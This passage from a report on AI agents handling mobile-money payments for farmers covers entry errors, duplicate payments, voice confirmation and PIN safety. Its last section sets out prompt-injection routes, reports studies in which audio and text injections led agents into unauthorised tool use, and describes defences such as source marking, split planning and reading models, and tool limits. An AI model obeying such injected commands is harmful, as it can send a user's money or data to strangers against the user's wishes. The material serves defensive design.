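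| Method | Wrong entries | Error rate | Reports with an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic form | 12 of 286 | 4.2% | 10 of 26 | 99 seconds |
| Coded SMS | 13 of 286 | 4.5% | 10 of 26 | 97 seconds |
| Dictation to a person | 1 of 220 | 0.45% | 1 of 20 | 140 seconds |

A small error rate per entry adds up. A seed order with three typed fields, for the till number, the amount and the quantity, is correct only if all three are. If errors are independent and occur at the rate for forms:

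1 − (1 − 0.042)³ = 1 − 0.958³ = 0.121

About 12% of orders would contain at least one error. The same formula predicts errors in 38% of reports with 11 entries, which matches the 10 out of 26 that the study found. With only 26 reports, the match could be partly luck.

The average also combines groups with very different error rates. On forms, the health workers got 7.6% of entries wrong and the hospital staff 1.3%. By the same formula, 21% of three-field orders from the health workers would contain an error, against 4% from the hospital staff. Patnaik and colleagues could not identify the cause because the groups differed in age, education, phone ownership and training. Everyone had completed two error-free practice reports on both the form and the SMS before the test, so a farmer with no training might do worse.

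Software could not have caught most of the 12 mistakes on forms, because only three were evident from the values alone, such as a temperature of 108.0 instead of 100.8. A weight of 67 instead of 68 looks normal, and so would 1,600 shillings instead of 1,500. Out of 1,000 three-field orders, about 121 would contain an error. If users caught 80% of those at the confirmation, the rate assumed in the earlier calculation of when to ask, about 24 wrong orders would still go through.

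Dictation was roughly ten times more accurate, but this doesn't show that speech is safer than typing, because the person taking the calls confirmed each entry by repeating it and waiting for the caller to agree. The form and the SMS had no such step. The only dictation error was a typing slip by the call-taker. The result also doesn't measure the accuracy of speech recognition, since a human did the listening. Only one participant liked dictation best, and the poor line was largely to blame.

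Safaricom has tried to catch typing errors by making people enter the recipient's number twice. Techish's *Safaricom now requires users to reconfirm M-PESA recipient number* (2025) describes an apparent pilot in which some SIM toolkit users had to re-enter the number after reaching the PIN stage. Some welcomed the extra step, while others thought that seeing the recipient's name was enough. A person is unlikely to make the same mistake twice, but if 4.2% of entries contain an error, the two numbers would differ in about 8% of payments and need correcting. Retyping also wouldn't catch a wrong number supplied by an agent, because the farmer would copy it both times. Safaricom's support staff advised users who disliked the extra step to switch to its smartphone apps, which people with feature phones can't use.

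An agent can remove most of the typing. If the farmer chooses a saved shop and types only the amount, the expected error rate falls from 12% to about 4%. Safaricom's AI Pay, the receipt reader mentioned earlier, fills in both the amount and the merchant's number, even from a handwritten receipt. Ngugi reports that the customer then approves the payment with the usual M-Pesa PIN or a fingerprint, so the AI's draft still goes through the provider's ordinary approval step, as in the five-step sequence.

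The app that contains AI Pay has more than seven million downloads, and Safaricom's *My OneApp* listing presents AI Pay alongside QR and contactless payments. Safaricom does not appear to have published how often the system misreads a receipt. If the software reads a handwritten 1 as a 7, the result could be another shop's till number. People may also check a pre-filled form less carefully than one they typed themselves, so the registered name on the last screen matters more.

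On a basic phone, the shop could instead text its till number to the agent, and the farmer would check the name in the provider's prompt. But the text would come from an outsider, so the payment software should treat the number as unverified.

### Dropped sessions and late messages

Sometimes the farmer enters the PIN, the screen goes blank, and no result appears. The payment may or may not have gone through. A sensible person will probably try again, and a system that doesn't check for duplicates will then pay twice if the first payment succeeded.

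Interrupted sessions are normal on USSD. In the second stage of the eKichabi pilot, Weld and colleagues gave 107 people in four villages free access to the directory for about a month and logged 1,883 sessions. Only 30.8% ended at the details of a business. Users may have learned what they needed from an earlier screen in some of the other sessions, but some sessions ended because the user made an error or the operator's time limit expired. Focus groups reported that these time limits had frustrated novices who were still reading.

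Almost everyone in the focus groups who made an error closed the session and redialled, even though the menu had an option to go back. One participant explained that other USSD services lacked this option. When the researchers grouped sessions within ten minutes of each other, the average group contained 2.78 sessions, and 54% of groups included at least one session that reached a business.

Repeating a directory lookup does no harm, but repeating a payment can charge the user twice. Suppose a service handles 10,000 payments a month, 2% of sessions drop after the user enters the PIN but before the result arrives, and half of those users try again. Without protection against duplicates, the service would make 100 double payments a month. At 1,500 shillings each, users would pay an extra 150,000 shillings.

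Giving each order a unique request number prevents this if repeat attempts keep the same number. The payment software should assign the number, because a language model may treat the farmer's second text as a new order. In the example below, request 4821 expires at 10:12.

| Time | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Jembe sends request 4821 to the provider | The provider pushes the PIN prompt |
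| 10:03 | The farmer enters the PIN and the session drops | The provider pays once and marks 4821 as paid |
| 10:05 | The farmer texts "pay tumaini 1500" again | Jembe's payment software finds a recent matching order and asks the provider about 4821 |
| 10:05 | The provider answers that 4821 is paid | Jembe tells the farmer, who can ask for a second order if they want one |
| 10:06 | A network fault delivers the original request again | The provider returns the earlier result and moves no money |

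If the provider doesn't answer at 10:05, the payment software should record the result as unknown. It must not report a failure or send a new request, because the first payment may have succeeded. It should keep checking the status of 4821 and tell the farmer not to pay again yet. When the farmer wants a second bag, the software creates a new request, and the farmer approves it through a new PIN prompt.

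The provider also has to check the request number, record it as used and move the money as one indivisible operation. Otherwise two copies that arrive at the same time could both pass the check before the number is recorded as used.

The European regulation has a similar rule, under which a provider may accept each authentication code only once. This stops somebody from reusing an old approval, but it does not stop an agent from creating two requests for the same order, each with its own valid code. The request number has to prevent that duplication.

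An expiry time deals with late messages, which are mainly a problem with SMS. Suppose the farmer texts "YES" to a seed offer at 10:03, but the message doesn't arrive until 14:00. By then the price may have risen, or the farmer may have paid in cash. Jembe may also be waiting for an answer about something else, such as a 4,000-shilling fertiliser order, and could apply the "YES" to that.

For SMS bookings, the farmer should therefore reply with the request number rather than a bare "YES". If the number has expired, the service makes no booking and texts back that the offer has ended. For payments, the provider should check the expiry time against its own clock when the PIN arrives, because the farmer may answer long after the agent sends the request. A ten-minute limit gives a slow reader time to redial once or twice. A shorter limit would make more legitimate requests fail, while a limit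 of several hours would let the farmer approve a price that is no longer available.

As at sign-up, a session that closes before the provider receives a correct PIN should not count as agreement. That way, people who hang up to correct a mistake, as most of the Tanzanian users did, will not have paid anyone.

### Harmless steps that add up

The farmer can approve something they had forbidden even when the prompt shows the right amount and payee. Suppose the farmer tells Jembe to buy the seed "only if the price includes transport". Jembe pays Tumaini Seeds 1,500 shillings, and later asks the farmer to approve 300 for a motorcycle driver to deliver it. The second request looks reasonable by itself and breaks the farmer's condition only when combined with the first.

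*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in office work. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, but the request doesn't show what the file contains.

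The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each person decided on 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
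| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Whether stating the consequence helped further is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people gave seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each screen. Half the requests in the study were bad, whereas real users would see far fewer and might pay less attention.

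These results come from AI agents' requests, but on full-sized screens. A feature phone cannot show a log of 12 steps, so a short statement of the combined effect is the only one of the two richer formats that could fit. For the delivery payment, Jembe could send this before the provider's PIN prompt:

Before the user enters a PIN, a confirmation menu can show the condition they set, what has already been paid and the new charge, as in "You said: only if price includes transport. Seed 1,500 paid 10:04. Now: transport 300 to JOHN OTIENO. Total 1,800. 1 Go to PIN 2 Stop".

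This message takes 133 characters. Jembe's company has to supply it, because the provider never saw the farmer's condition. A conventional program should assemble the text from the farmer's exact words and the payment records, because a prompt injection could make a language model leave out the condition. As in the study, the message gives the facts and lets the user judge whether they break the instruction.

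Hossain and colleagues warn that people may trust a summary that sounds confident but is wrong, and their screen let users open the evidence behind each statement. A basic phone can offer only a crude substitute, such as a third menu option that lists the earlier payments one by one.

Software can block some violations without human judgment. The team also tested a program that tracked where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's policy or that it lacked the evidence to assess. With two small open models, each attacked 120 times, the program cut the number of harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Payment software can enforce the farmer's rule "spend no more than 1,500 in all" by adding up the sums, so it should refuse the extra 300 shillings without sending a prompt. "Only if the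 price includes transport" is harder to check by arithmetic, so it is worth asking the farmer about that condition.

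## Confirming an action during a voice call

A spoken confirmation has to be shorter than a written one because the listener must remember it. A farmer who confirms the seed payment on a screen can check the shop's name again before pressing a key, but on a call the farmer has to remember the name and the amount. The good written prompt in the previous section gives seven details, and few people could remember all of them after hearing them once.

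Speech also brings new risks. The software may mishear the farmer, or pick up a radio or another person in the room. People nearby may overhear the payment details.

No one appears to have published a test of an AI agent that takes payment approvals by phone call. The closest evidence comes from India's phone payment services and from older research on recorded phone menus.

### Paying by phone call in India

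One of the four ways to use UPI 123PAY is to call an IVR line. NPCI's *The Future of Inclusive Payments* outlines several such calls. To pay an electricity bill:

1. The caller dials a fixed number and chooses a language and a service.
2. The caller says the name of the electricity board, and software recognises it.
3. The caller keys in a customer number.
4. The system looks up the bill.
5. The caller keys in the UPI PIN, and the payment goes through.

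First-time callers also say the name of their bank and set a PIN. Speech recognition therefore only has to match a name to a known list, while callers enter the customer number and PIN on the keypad. The outline has no read-back between the bill and the PIN, but the live service may include one, so an inspector should call it to check.

Lonkar, Menon and Pathak (2023) found that callers often had to repeat their bank's name before the service could match it, because of background noise or differences in pronunciation. They could type the name instead, but preferred to speak. The service did not remember frequent payees, so callers had to start again each time. Some first-time users needed help to enter their card details and create a PIN, which gives the helper a chance to learn both.

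UPI, a later extension, lets the caller speak the whole request. OpenGov Asia gives the example of asking the app BHIM to "make a ten-rupee payment to Aditya", a saved contact. According to NPCI's *Conversational Payments on UPI*, software then turns the speech into text, translates it into English, works out what the caller wants, checks that interpretation and speaks the result.

| | UPI 123PAY by IVR | Hello! UPI on a call |
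|---|---|---|
| What the caller says | The name of a bank or biller | The whole request |
| What the caller keys in | Customer number, some amounts, PIN | PIN |
| What a recognition error can change | The bank or biller | The payee, the amount or the type of action |

The translation step could also cause problems. *Tumaini* is the Swahili word for hope, so a similar system in Kenya might search for Hope Seeds instead of Tumaini Seeds. The software should match payee names against the farmer's saved list before it translates anything.

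Under the rules that OpenGov Asia reports, a Hello! UPI caller must enter the PIN on the keypad of the phone that made the call, although NPCI says in its paper that the service relies solely on voice. The service must also get the user's consent before it turns on voice payments, and offer a way to turn them off.

### Where the PIN goes

In a UPI smartphone app, the user types the PIN into a secure component called the common library. A basic phone on a call has no such component. NPCI's *Empowering feature phones with innovative digital payment capabilities* describes a replacement that runs on NPCI's premises, the Server Side Common Library. The payer's payment bank passes the PIN to this library, which encrypts it for the payment. Hello! UPI calls presumably work the same way, because NPCI built the service on 123PAY.

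The PIN travels as keypad tones to the company that runs the call before it reaches the bank. NPCI forbids that company to store the PIN and requires it to encrypt what the user enters. The company must also block conference calls during a payment, so that a third person cannot listen in, and provide a fallback when the software fails to capture the caller's speech. KPMG's *Unified Payments Interface UPI Information Security Compliance Framework 2025* (2025) lists voice-based service providers among those the UPI security framework affects.

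An AI agent that copied this arrangement would break the rule that the agent never sees the PIN. Even if the language model ignored the tones, anyone with a recording of the call could decode them. The agent should leave the call before the farmer enters the PIN, and an inspector should check that no recording continues after that point.

With two other 123PAY methods, the caller doesn't have to say who should get the money. At a shop with a sound device, the customer calls a number, holds the phone to the device, presses # after a tone, and enters the amount and PIN. With the missed-call method, the merchant registers the customer's number and the bill. The customer rings a number and hangs up, and the system immediately calls back and asks for the PIN. This is convenient, but customers learn to enter a PIN when somebody calls them, and a thief can fake the caller ID.

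### Availability and use

NPCI lists three phone numbers for the IVR service and three banks that offer it: IDFC First Bank, City Union Bank and NSDL Payments Bank. Lonkar and colleagues counted six languages in 2023, and the number has since grown to 11, according to NPCI's guide. The largest recent launch, PhonePe's feature-phone app, uses SMS instead of a call.

Inc42's *UPI's Digital Payment For Feature Phone Receives Over 37K Users, 21K Transactions* gives an early count that works out to less than one payment per user. Lonkar and colleagues still described uptake as slow in 2023. A search in early December 2026 found no current figures for 123PAY or Hello! UPI calls. NPCI should have these figures, because it told its members in an October 2024 circular to start labelling 123PAY transactions, according to Lexplosion's *NPCI issues guidelines on UPI features for UPI 123Pay*.

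Soon after the 2022 launch, NPCI expected voice to carry almost 10% of payments within five years. At UPI's current volume of about 750 million transactions a day, that would be almost 75 million by voice. *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI...* (Stan, 2026) reports that NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, still expects AI to bring growth, partly by helping people sign up by voice in several languages.

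### The Uganda field study

Unlike most research on phone menus, *Evaluation of IVR Data Collection UIs for Untrained Rural Users*, by Lerer, Ward and Amarasinghe, tested people without training them first. In 2009, the charity Project WET taught hygiene lessons to teachers in rural Uganda, and the researchers then used automated calls to ask more than 150 of them how they had used the materials. Most of the teachers had never used an IVR system, and the calls were in English, a second language for most of them.

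The first trial, with a few volunteers, failed almost completely. People said "Hello? Hello?" over the instructions and tried to start a conversation. The researchers added a chime and the words "You are not talking to a real person", and relied on a text message sent a day ahead. They then revised the survey several times and sent each version to different teachers.

| Version | Calls counted | Fully successful | Partly successful | Failed |
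|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad and speech | 13 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Speech only, with long instructions | 40 | 13 | 8 | 19 |
| Speech only, with short questions | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| The same short questions, recorded by a Ugandan speaker | 40 | 31 | 9 | 0 |

The table leaves out calls that had a bad line, reached the wrong person or ended in an early hang-up. Early hang-ups fell from 22 of 70 answered calls with the long instructions to 4 of 49 with the final version. Some of those 22 people may have hung up because they were confused, in which case the table understates the improvement.

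When a recording told teachers to press the 1 button to begin, 55% never managed it. Some said "Yes" or "1" instead. Lerer and colleagues suggest that people had trouble understanding the instruction, were not used to pressing keys during a call, and might miss the next words when they took the phone from their ear. Those who learned to press keys often stayed silent when a later question required a spoken answer.

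This is a warning for any payment call that switches between speaking and keying, but it does not show that speech recognition works better than a keypad. The system only recorded the teachers' answers, and people listened to them later. The keypad version had only 13 counted calls and used a foreign-sounding voice, and its difference from the first speech-only version was not statistically significant. Lerer and colleagues review earlier studies with conflicting results. In Gujarat, people with less than eight years of schooling did better with keys than with speech recognition, while another study found the reverse.

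Mobile money users may cope better than the teachers did because they already enter PINs, though usually while looking at a screen. A builder can reduce the risk by finishing all the speech before the keypad part begins, and by using a local speaker and the wording "press the 1 button", which the teachers found easier to follow than "press 1".

### How often software mishears a number

The December 2026 search found no error rates from 2025 or 2026 for speech recognition over phone lines in African or South Asian languages, either overall or for numbers and names. Companies are nevertheless selling the technology. *AI gets chatty in Swahili* (Russo, 2026) describes voice agents from Pawa AI that can answer business calls in Swahili, Kikuyu, Luo, Meru and Kamba, but gives no accuracy figures.

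A builder has to test the software on real calls and measure its accuracy for numbers and names separately. Average accuracy over all words can look good even if the software keeps mishearing the few words that matter. In Swahili, for example, three is *tatu* and five is *tano*, so one misheard syllable can turn 300 shillings into 500.

Small error rates add up quickly in a long number. If software gets each digit right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a ten-digit phone number is:

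1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 1 − 0.904 = 0.096, or about 10%

| Accuracy per digit | Four-digit amount wrong | Six-digit till number wrong | Ten-digit phone number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18.5% | 26.5% | 40.1% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster on noisy calls. At the same accuracy per digit, this clustering would mean fewer wrong numbers, but more mistakes in each wrong number.

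At 99% accuracy per digit, about 96 of every 1,000 spoken ten-digit phone numbers would be wrong. If callers caught 80% of those errors when the agent read the numbers back, 19 would remain. It is safer not to ask for spoken account numbers. The farmer can instead name a saved shop, so the software only has to choose among perhaps five names. For a new payee, the farmer can enter the number on the keypad.

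### Questions, read-back and keys

An agent on a call can ask for information or approval in several ways:

| Method | Example | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What would you like to do?" | Starting a request | Another answer gives the software another chance to mishear |
| Spoken yes or no | "Is that Tumaini Seeds?" | Checking one detail | "Yes" may mean only "I am listening", or come from someone else |
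| Full read-back | "Pay Tumaini Seeds 1,500 shillings" | Exposing a wrong payee or amount | The farmer may forget or stop listening |
| Keypad | "Press the 1 button to go on" | Approval | Hard for people who have not used keys during a call |

A payment needs more than one of these methods. An open question lets the farmer ask in ordinary words, a read-back exposes mistakes, and a key press gives a clearer answer than speech. The Ugandan teachers said "Yes, I am ready" when told to press a button, which shows how easily people say yes to be polite.

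Designers of spoken dialogue systems also distinguish between explicit and implicit confirmation. In explicit confirmation, the agent stops to ask whether a detail is right. In implicit confirmation, it includes the detail in its next question, as in "How much do you want to pay Tumaini Seeds?" This saves time, but the caller has to interrupt to correct a mistake. Implicit confirmation is good enough while the agent is collecting details, because a full read-back comes later, but it should never be the final approval of a payment.

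The best evidence for reading details back is still the Gujarat dictation test in the previous section. The listener in that test was a person, however, and software might not do as well.

NPCI's paper on conversational payments suggests asking "Did you mean...?" when a caller's words are unclear. This helps when one name is in doubt, but the agent should offer only payees the caller has already saved. Otherwise it might suggest a stranger with a similar name, and a hurried caller might accept.

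### A spoken confirmation for the seed payment

Suppose the farmer calls Jembe and asks it to pay for the seed. The payment software freezes the request, as it would for a text order, and a conventional program takes over from the language model to read the request back. The program takes the shop's name from the provider's records, so if Jembe misheard the name, the farmer can notice the mistake.

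| Point in the call | What the farmer hears | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Read-back | "Pay Tumaini Seeds. One thousand five hundred shillings. That is one, five, zero, zero. The fee is three shillings." | The program ignores any key until it has finished |
| Choice | "To stop, hang up or press the 2 button. To go on, press the 1 button." | The program waits ten seconds |
| First silence | The read-back and the choice again | The program waits another ten seconds |
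| Second silence | "You did not press a button. I have not paid anyone. Goodbye." | The program cancels the request |
| The farmer presses 1 | "Please hang up. Look for Tumaini Seeds and 1,500 on your screen, then enter your PIN. Never say your PIN aloud." | The call ends, and the provider sends its PIN prompt |

The read-back and the choice take under 20 seconds at two words a second. Saying the digits separately helps listeners distinguish fifteen hundred from fifty hundred. The script leaves out the till number because most people would not recognise it by ear, and the provider's screen shows it.

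The ten-second wait is a guess that a builder should test. The Ugandan survey ended a spoken answer after three seconds of silence, but a farmer who has to lower the phone and find a key needs longer. A dropped call or any key other than 1 also cancels the request.

Speech can still stop the payment. If the software hears "no", "wait" or "stop", it should cancel, even if it's unsure who spoke. Having to make another call because of a misheard "no" is better for the farmer than risking 1,500 shillings on a misheard "yes".

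A farmer who cannot read the PIN prompt needs another way to approve the payment. The provider could run a voice line that the farmer would dial to hear the stored payment details and key in the PIN, without the PIN passing through Jembe's equipment. The farmer should always dial that number personally and never enter a PIN on an incoming call.

### A recognised voice is not approval

Speech recognition identifies the words a caller said, while speaker recognition estimates whose voice it was. Some services use speaker recognition to identify customers. The redesigned cash withdrawal in Nairobi used it and also required the customer's PIN.

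A voice match should never be enough to release money, and cloned voices, covered earlier, are only one reason. Even a genuine match shows only that the farmer was speaking, and they may have been talking to a child or a shopkeeper in the same room. NPCI's paper lists telling speakers apart among the tasks that were still difficult for voice assistants in 2023. And if someone copies a farmer's voice, the farmer can't change it as they could a stolen PIN.

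A failed voice match is weak evidence too, since a cold or a bad line can change how someone sounds. The agent can ask for more proof after a mismatch, but it should not lock the account.

### Access and privacy

The case for speech is strongest for people who cannot use text. NPCI's paper reports that about 287 million adults in India cannot read and that some dialects have no written form. Speech also helps blind users. With a text menu, these people often need a helper, who learns the amount, the payee and perhaps the PIN, so a call can be more private even if a neighbour might overhear it.

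For someone who can read, USSD is usually more private than a voice call. When a farmer speaks a request, people nearby can hear whom the farmer is paying and how much. The agent's voice is harder to overhear, unless the farmer turns on the loudspeaker to press keys while listening. In a crowded shop, a thief could learn that the farmer has money to spend.

The agent can limit what people nearby overhear by letting the farmer switch to the keypad at any time, referring to each saved shop by a number, and mentioning the balance only when asked. It should still read back the payee and amount, because otherwise the farmer would approve a payment without hearing what it was. If the farmer cannot listen in private, the agent can offer to save the request for later or send it as a USSD menu.

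Stored recordings are a separate privacy risk. NPCI's paper recommends that services ask for consent before they store personal information, explain how they use voice data, and let users erase it. A farmer who refuses to let the service store their voice should still be able to pay, because the provider's record of the key press and PIN is better proof of approval than the recording.

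## Keeping outside messages and speech from steering the agent

The agent usually receives text or speech from people other than the farmer. When it orders seed, for example, it may read a dealer's reply and a price list and, on a call, hear a shopkeeper talking in the background. Any of these can contain a prompt injection.

Research on prompt injection deals with AI agents directly, not with banks or mobile money, but the tests used computers, smartphones and simulated tools. Nobody appears to have published an attack test over SMS, USSD or an ordinary phone line.

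### Where outside words get in

| Route | Who can supply the words | Why the agent may take them for the farmer's |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Anyone who knows the agent's number | The sender may fake the farmer's number |
| Forwarded text | Whoever wrote the original | It comes from the farmer's real number |
| Payment note | Anyone who sends the farmer money | It sits inside the provider's genuine record |
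| Payee name | Whoever registered the till | It appears in an official list |
| Search result or price list | The page's owner, and anyone who can post there | The agent fetched it to help the farmer |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose words the agent saved earlier | It looks like something the farmer once said |
| Another voice on a call | A bystander, or a radio | It arrives in the same stream of sound |

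Checking the sender does not help with a forwarded text, because the farmer did send it. Stored memory can delay the damage. If the agent saves a false till number in March, it may use that number in October, when nobody remembers where it came from.

A basic phone has one advantage over a smartphone, which is that the agent runs on a server and cannot open the phone's inbox. A scam text reaches the agent only if the farmer forwards it or the sender texts the agent's own number. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that on smartphones, ordinary messages, including SMS, could trigger actions by Google's Gemini assistant. Google learned of this in August 2025 and confirmed that November that a better content filter had stopped the attacks.

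### Why a model confuses data with instructions

A language model receives the farmer's request and outside text, such as the doctored price list in the earlier example, as one stream. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this mixing a fundamental vulnerability because nothing built into the stream separates instructions from data.

Developers can label outside text and train the model to ignore orders in it. This lowers the risk, but the model still has to judge from the text itself which orders to obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that an outsider can forge anything that depends on how text looks. For example, a message can imitate a system notice or a label.

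Some models now resist such attacks well. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models without added defences, attacking each 949 times. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against reading this as immunity, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition got past every leading model they tried. A well-trained model helps, but a payment service also needs protection that still works when the model fails.

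### Other voices on a call

A call picks up sounds near the phone, so a bystander's speech can reach the agent along with the farmer's. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues measured how often AI agents follow a hostile command that overlaps with a harmless request. Their benchmark, published in July 2026, contains 2,160 such audio samples across eight kinds of task, including finance and smart-home control. The hostile commands are disguised in ten ways. Some are inaudible to people, some sound like noise, and some are audible but hard to understand.

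The team tested 11 agents on the samples with simulated tools, and another language model helped to judge which request each agent had followed. On average, the agents obeyed the hostile command 49.37% of the time, with a range from 26.95% to 69.10%. The share of the user's harmless requests that they carried out correctly fell from 75.95% without an attack to 25.22% with one.

A low attack rate did not always indicate safety. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate but completed only 42% of ordinary requests when nobody interfered, so it may have failed to make out the hostile speech. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate and completed 93% of those requests.

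An outsider can also tamper with a recording, such as a voice message the user wants summarised, before the agent hears it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, tried this on three commercial voice agents in April 2026. Their recordings triggered unauthorised tool use in 58% of trials on Microsoft Azure's agent, and in 65% and 41% on two agents from Mistral AI. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers chose 50 recordings that had already worked on related models in the laboratory, so the rates show that such attacks can transfer to commercial products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

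Neither study reports a test with phone-quality sound. Chen and colleagues sent their recordings to the agents over the internet, and Liu and colleagues' live tests included a smartphone assistant. The narrow range of sound on an ordinary call might spoil some attacks, but it might also remove clues that a defence needs. Both teams tested models that take in sound directly, whereas services such as Ask Viamo Anything convert speech to text first. Attacks aimed at the sound may work less well on those services, but a bystander's plain words would still appear in the transcript.

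Liu and colleagues built a defence that splits the sound into separate voices and blocks the request if a second voice seems to be giving a command. Averaged over the ten disguises, it cut the attack rate from 49% to about 14%. Out of 200 harmless commands in each setting, it wrongly flagged 1 with street traffic in the background, 28 (14%) in cafeteria noise and 70 (35%) in a small meeting room where several people were talking. A farmer calling from a busy market may therefore have more trouble than one calling from the roadside.

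A detector can instead check speech for hostile content, regardless of who is speaking. In *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a detector from the company Emvo. It missed 7 of 300 malicious clips (2.33%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 safe ones. But actors had recorded the clips in English in a studio, and four of the seven missed clips had heavy background noise. Ranjan and colleagues say they have not tested the detector on 8 kHz telephone audio.

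A voice agent can use such tools to decide when to ask the farmer to repeat a request, but it should never release a payment just because the result is clean.

### Marking who supplied each item

Stronger defences use conventional software to limit what the model can do, and they begin with a record of where each item came from. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* sets three conditions for such a record:

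- The software assigns the mark according to the channel that delivered the item, never according to its wording.
- The software can check the mark before any action, and no outsider can change it.
- Nothing that carries the mark "data" can start an action reserved for commands.

Jembe's server can meet the first condition for most items. It can mark each line as coming from the farmer's USSD session, the provider's records, a dealer's text or a web page before the line reaches any model. It should mark an SMS from the farmer's number as less trustworthy than a USSD entry, because somebody may have faked the sender. Such an SMS can start a draft but cannot approve a payment.

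The source of forwarded texts and speech is harder to identify. The server cannot tell whether the farmer wrote a text or forwarded it, so Jembe could ask "1 My own request 2 Somebody sent me this", and treat any new payment number as an outsider's until it has better evidence. On a call, the server can mark speech only as "heard on the call", whether it comes from the farmer, the shopkeeper or the radio. It should mark key presses as more trustworthy, because background speech cannot produce them.

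The marks also have to stay with the information. A model's summary of a dealer's text still contains the dealer's claims, so it should carry the dealer's mark.

Marks can fail to show an outsider's influence over a choice. Suppose the farmer tells Jembe to pay 1,500 shillings if the dealer confirms delivery, and nothing otherwise. Both amounts come from the farmer and carry the farmer's mark, but the dealer's text determines which one applies. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that marks that track data but not such choices are not enough for every plan. The software should also mark the payment as depending on the dealer.

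### One model to plan, another to read

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in outside text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees and works through ten case studies, from a booking assistant to a medical chatbot.

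| Design | How Jembe could use it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to one of a few fixed actions and never reads the results | Requests that the developers did not foresee fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its steps before it reads any dealer's text | Outside text can alter the details within a step |
| Map-reduce | A fresh copy of the model reads each price list and returns only a price | A dealer can falsify its own entry |
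| Two models | One model plans and has tools; the other reads outside text and has none | The reading model can return a false value |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program that calls the reading model and the tools | The program can process a false value |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the original message before the model writes its reply | Hostile content may survive in what remains |

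The design with two models suits a seed order well. Suppose the farmer texts "Buy 10 kg maize seed from Tumaini if it costs 1,500 or less". The order then goes through these steps:

1. The planning model sees only the farmer's text. It writes a plan: get Tumaini's price list, find the price of 10 kg of maize seed, and draft a payment if the price is 1,500 or less.
2. A conventional program fetches the price list and gives it to the reading model.
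3. The reading model returns a number. It cannot send a text, make a payment or write to the planning model.
4. The program checks that the answer is a whole number within a sensible range, compares it with 1,500, and drafts the payment to the saved shop.

The number in the third step is a typed value, one that must fit a form the program sets in advance. If the price list contains a hidden order to pay someone else, the reading model may be fooled, but it has no way to pass the order on. Some types leave an outsider far more room than others:

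| Value the reading model may return | Possible answers | Harm from a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| In stock, yes or no | 2 | A missed or pointless order |
| One of five saved shops | 5 | An order to the wrong known shop |
| A whole price from KSh 500 to 3,000 | 2,501 | A wrong decision about whether to buy |
| A six-digit till number | 1,000,000 | A payment to anyone with a till |
| Free text | Almost unlimited | A new instruction to whatever model reads it next |

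Requiring a value to have a set type, such as a number, keeps sentences out but doesn't ensure that the value is true. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) calls the use of false values a data-flow attack. The risk is greater when the agent has to choose among outsiders, because one of them can write a listing that misleads the reading model into picking it. If the farmer asks for the cheapest seed, Jembe should therefore compare only approved shops.

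CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines most of these ideas. Its planning model writes a Python program from the user's request, and a separate model processes outside text. The program can choose between branches the planner wrote, but outside text cannot add new ones. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before every use of a tool. It can then block an action if injected text has changed the recipient's address.

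### Rules for payments and tools

The policies provide protection that typed values cannot. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for agents that use web browsers, has a rule that also suits payments. Unless a person approves, every consequential action and all its details must come only from trusted data. For the seed order, the till number must come from the approved list, and the amount must come from the farmer or fall within a limit that the farmer set. If either comes from a dealer's text, the payment software stops and asks for approval.

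If a fault in Jembe's software causes both the marks and the rules to fail, the provider's own check of the payee list, described earlier, is the remaining safeguard.

An agent should also have only the tools each task needs. Answering a question about armyworm doesn't require a payment tool, so the software should switch that tool off before the model reads anything from outside. Tools that are harmless separately can still do harm together. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that can only search for files and move them, which is enough to put private files on a public drive. If Jembe could both search the farmer's purchases and text any number, an injection might make it send the purchase history to a stranger. Its texting tool should therefore reach only the farmer and approved dealers.

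### What separation costs

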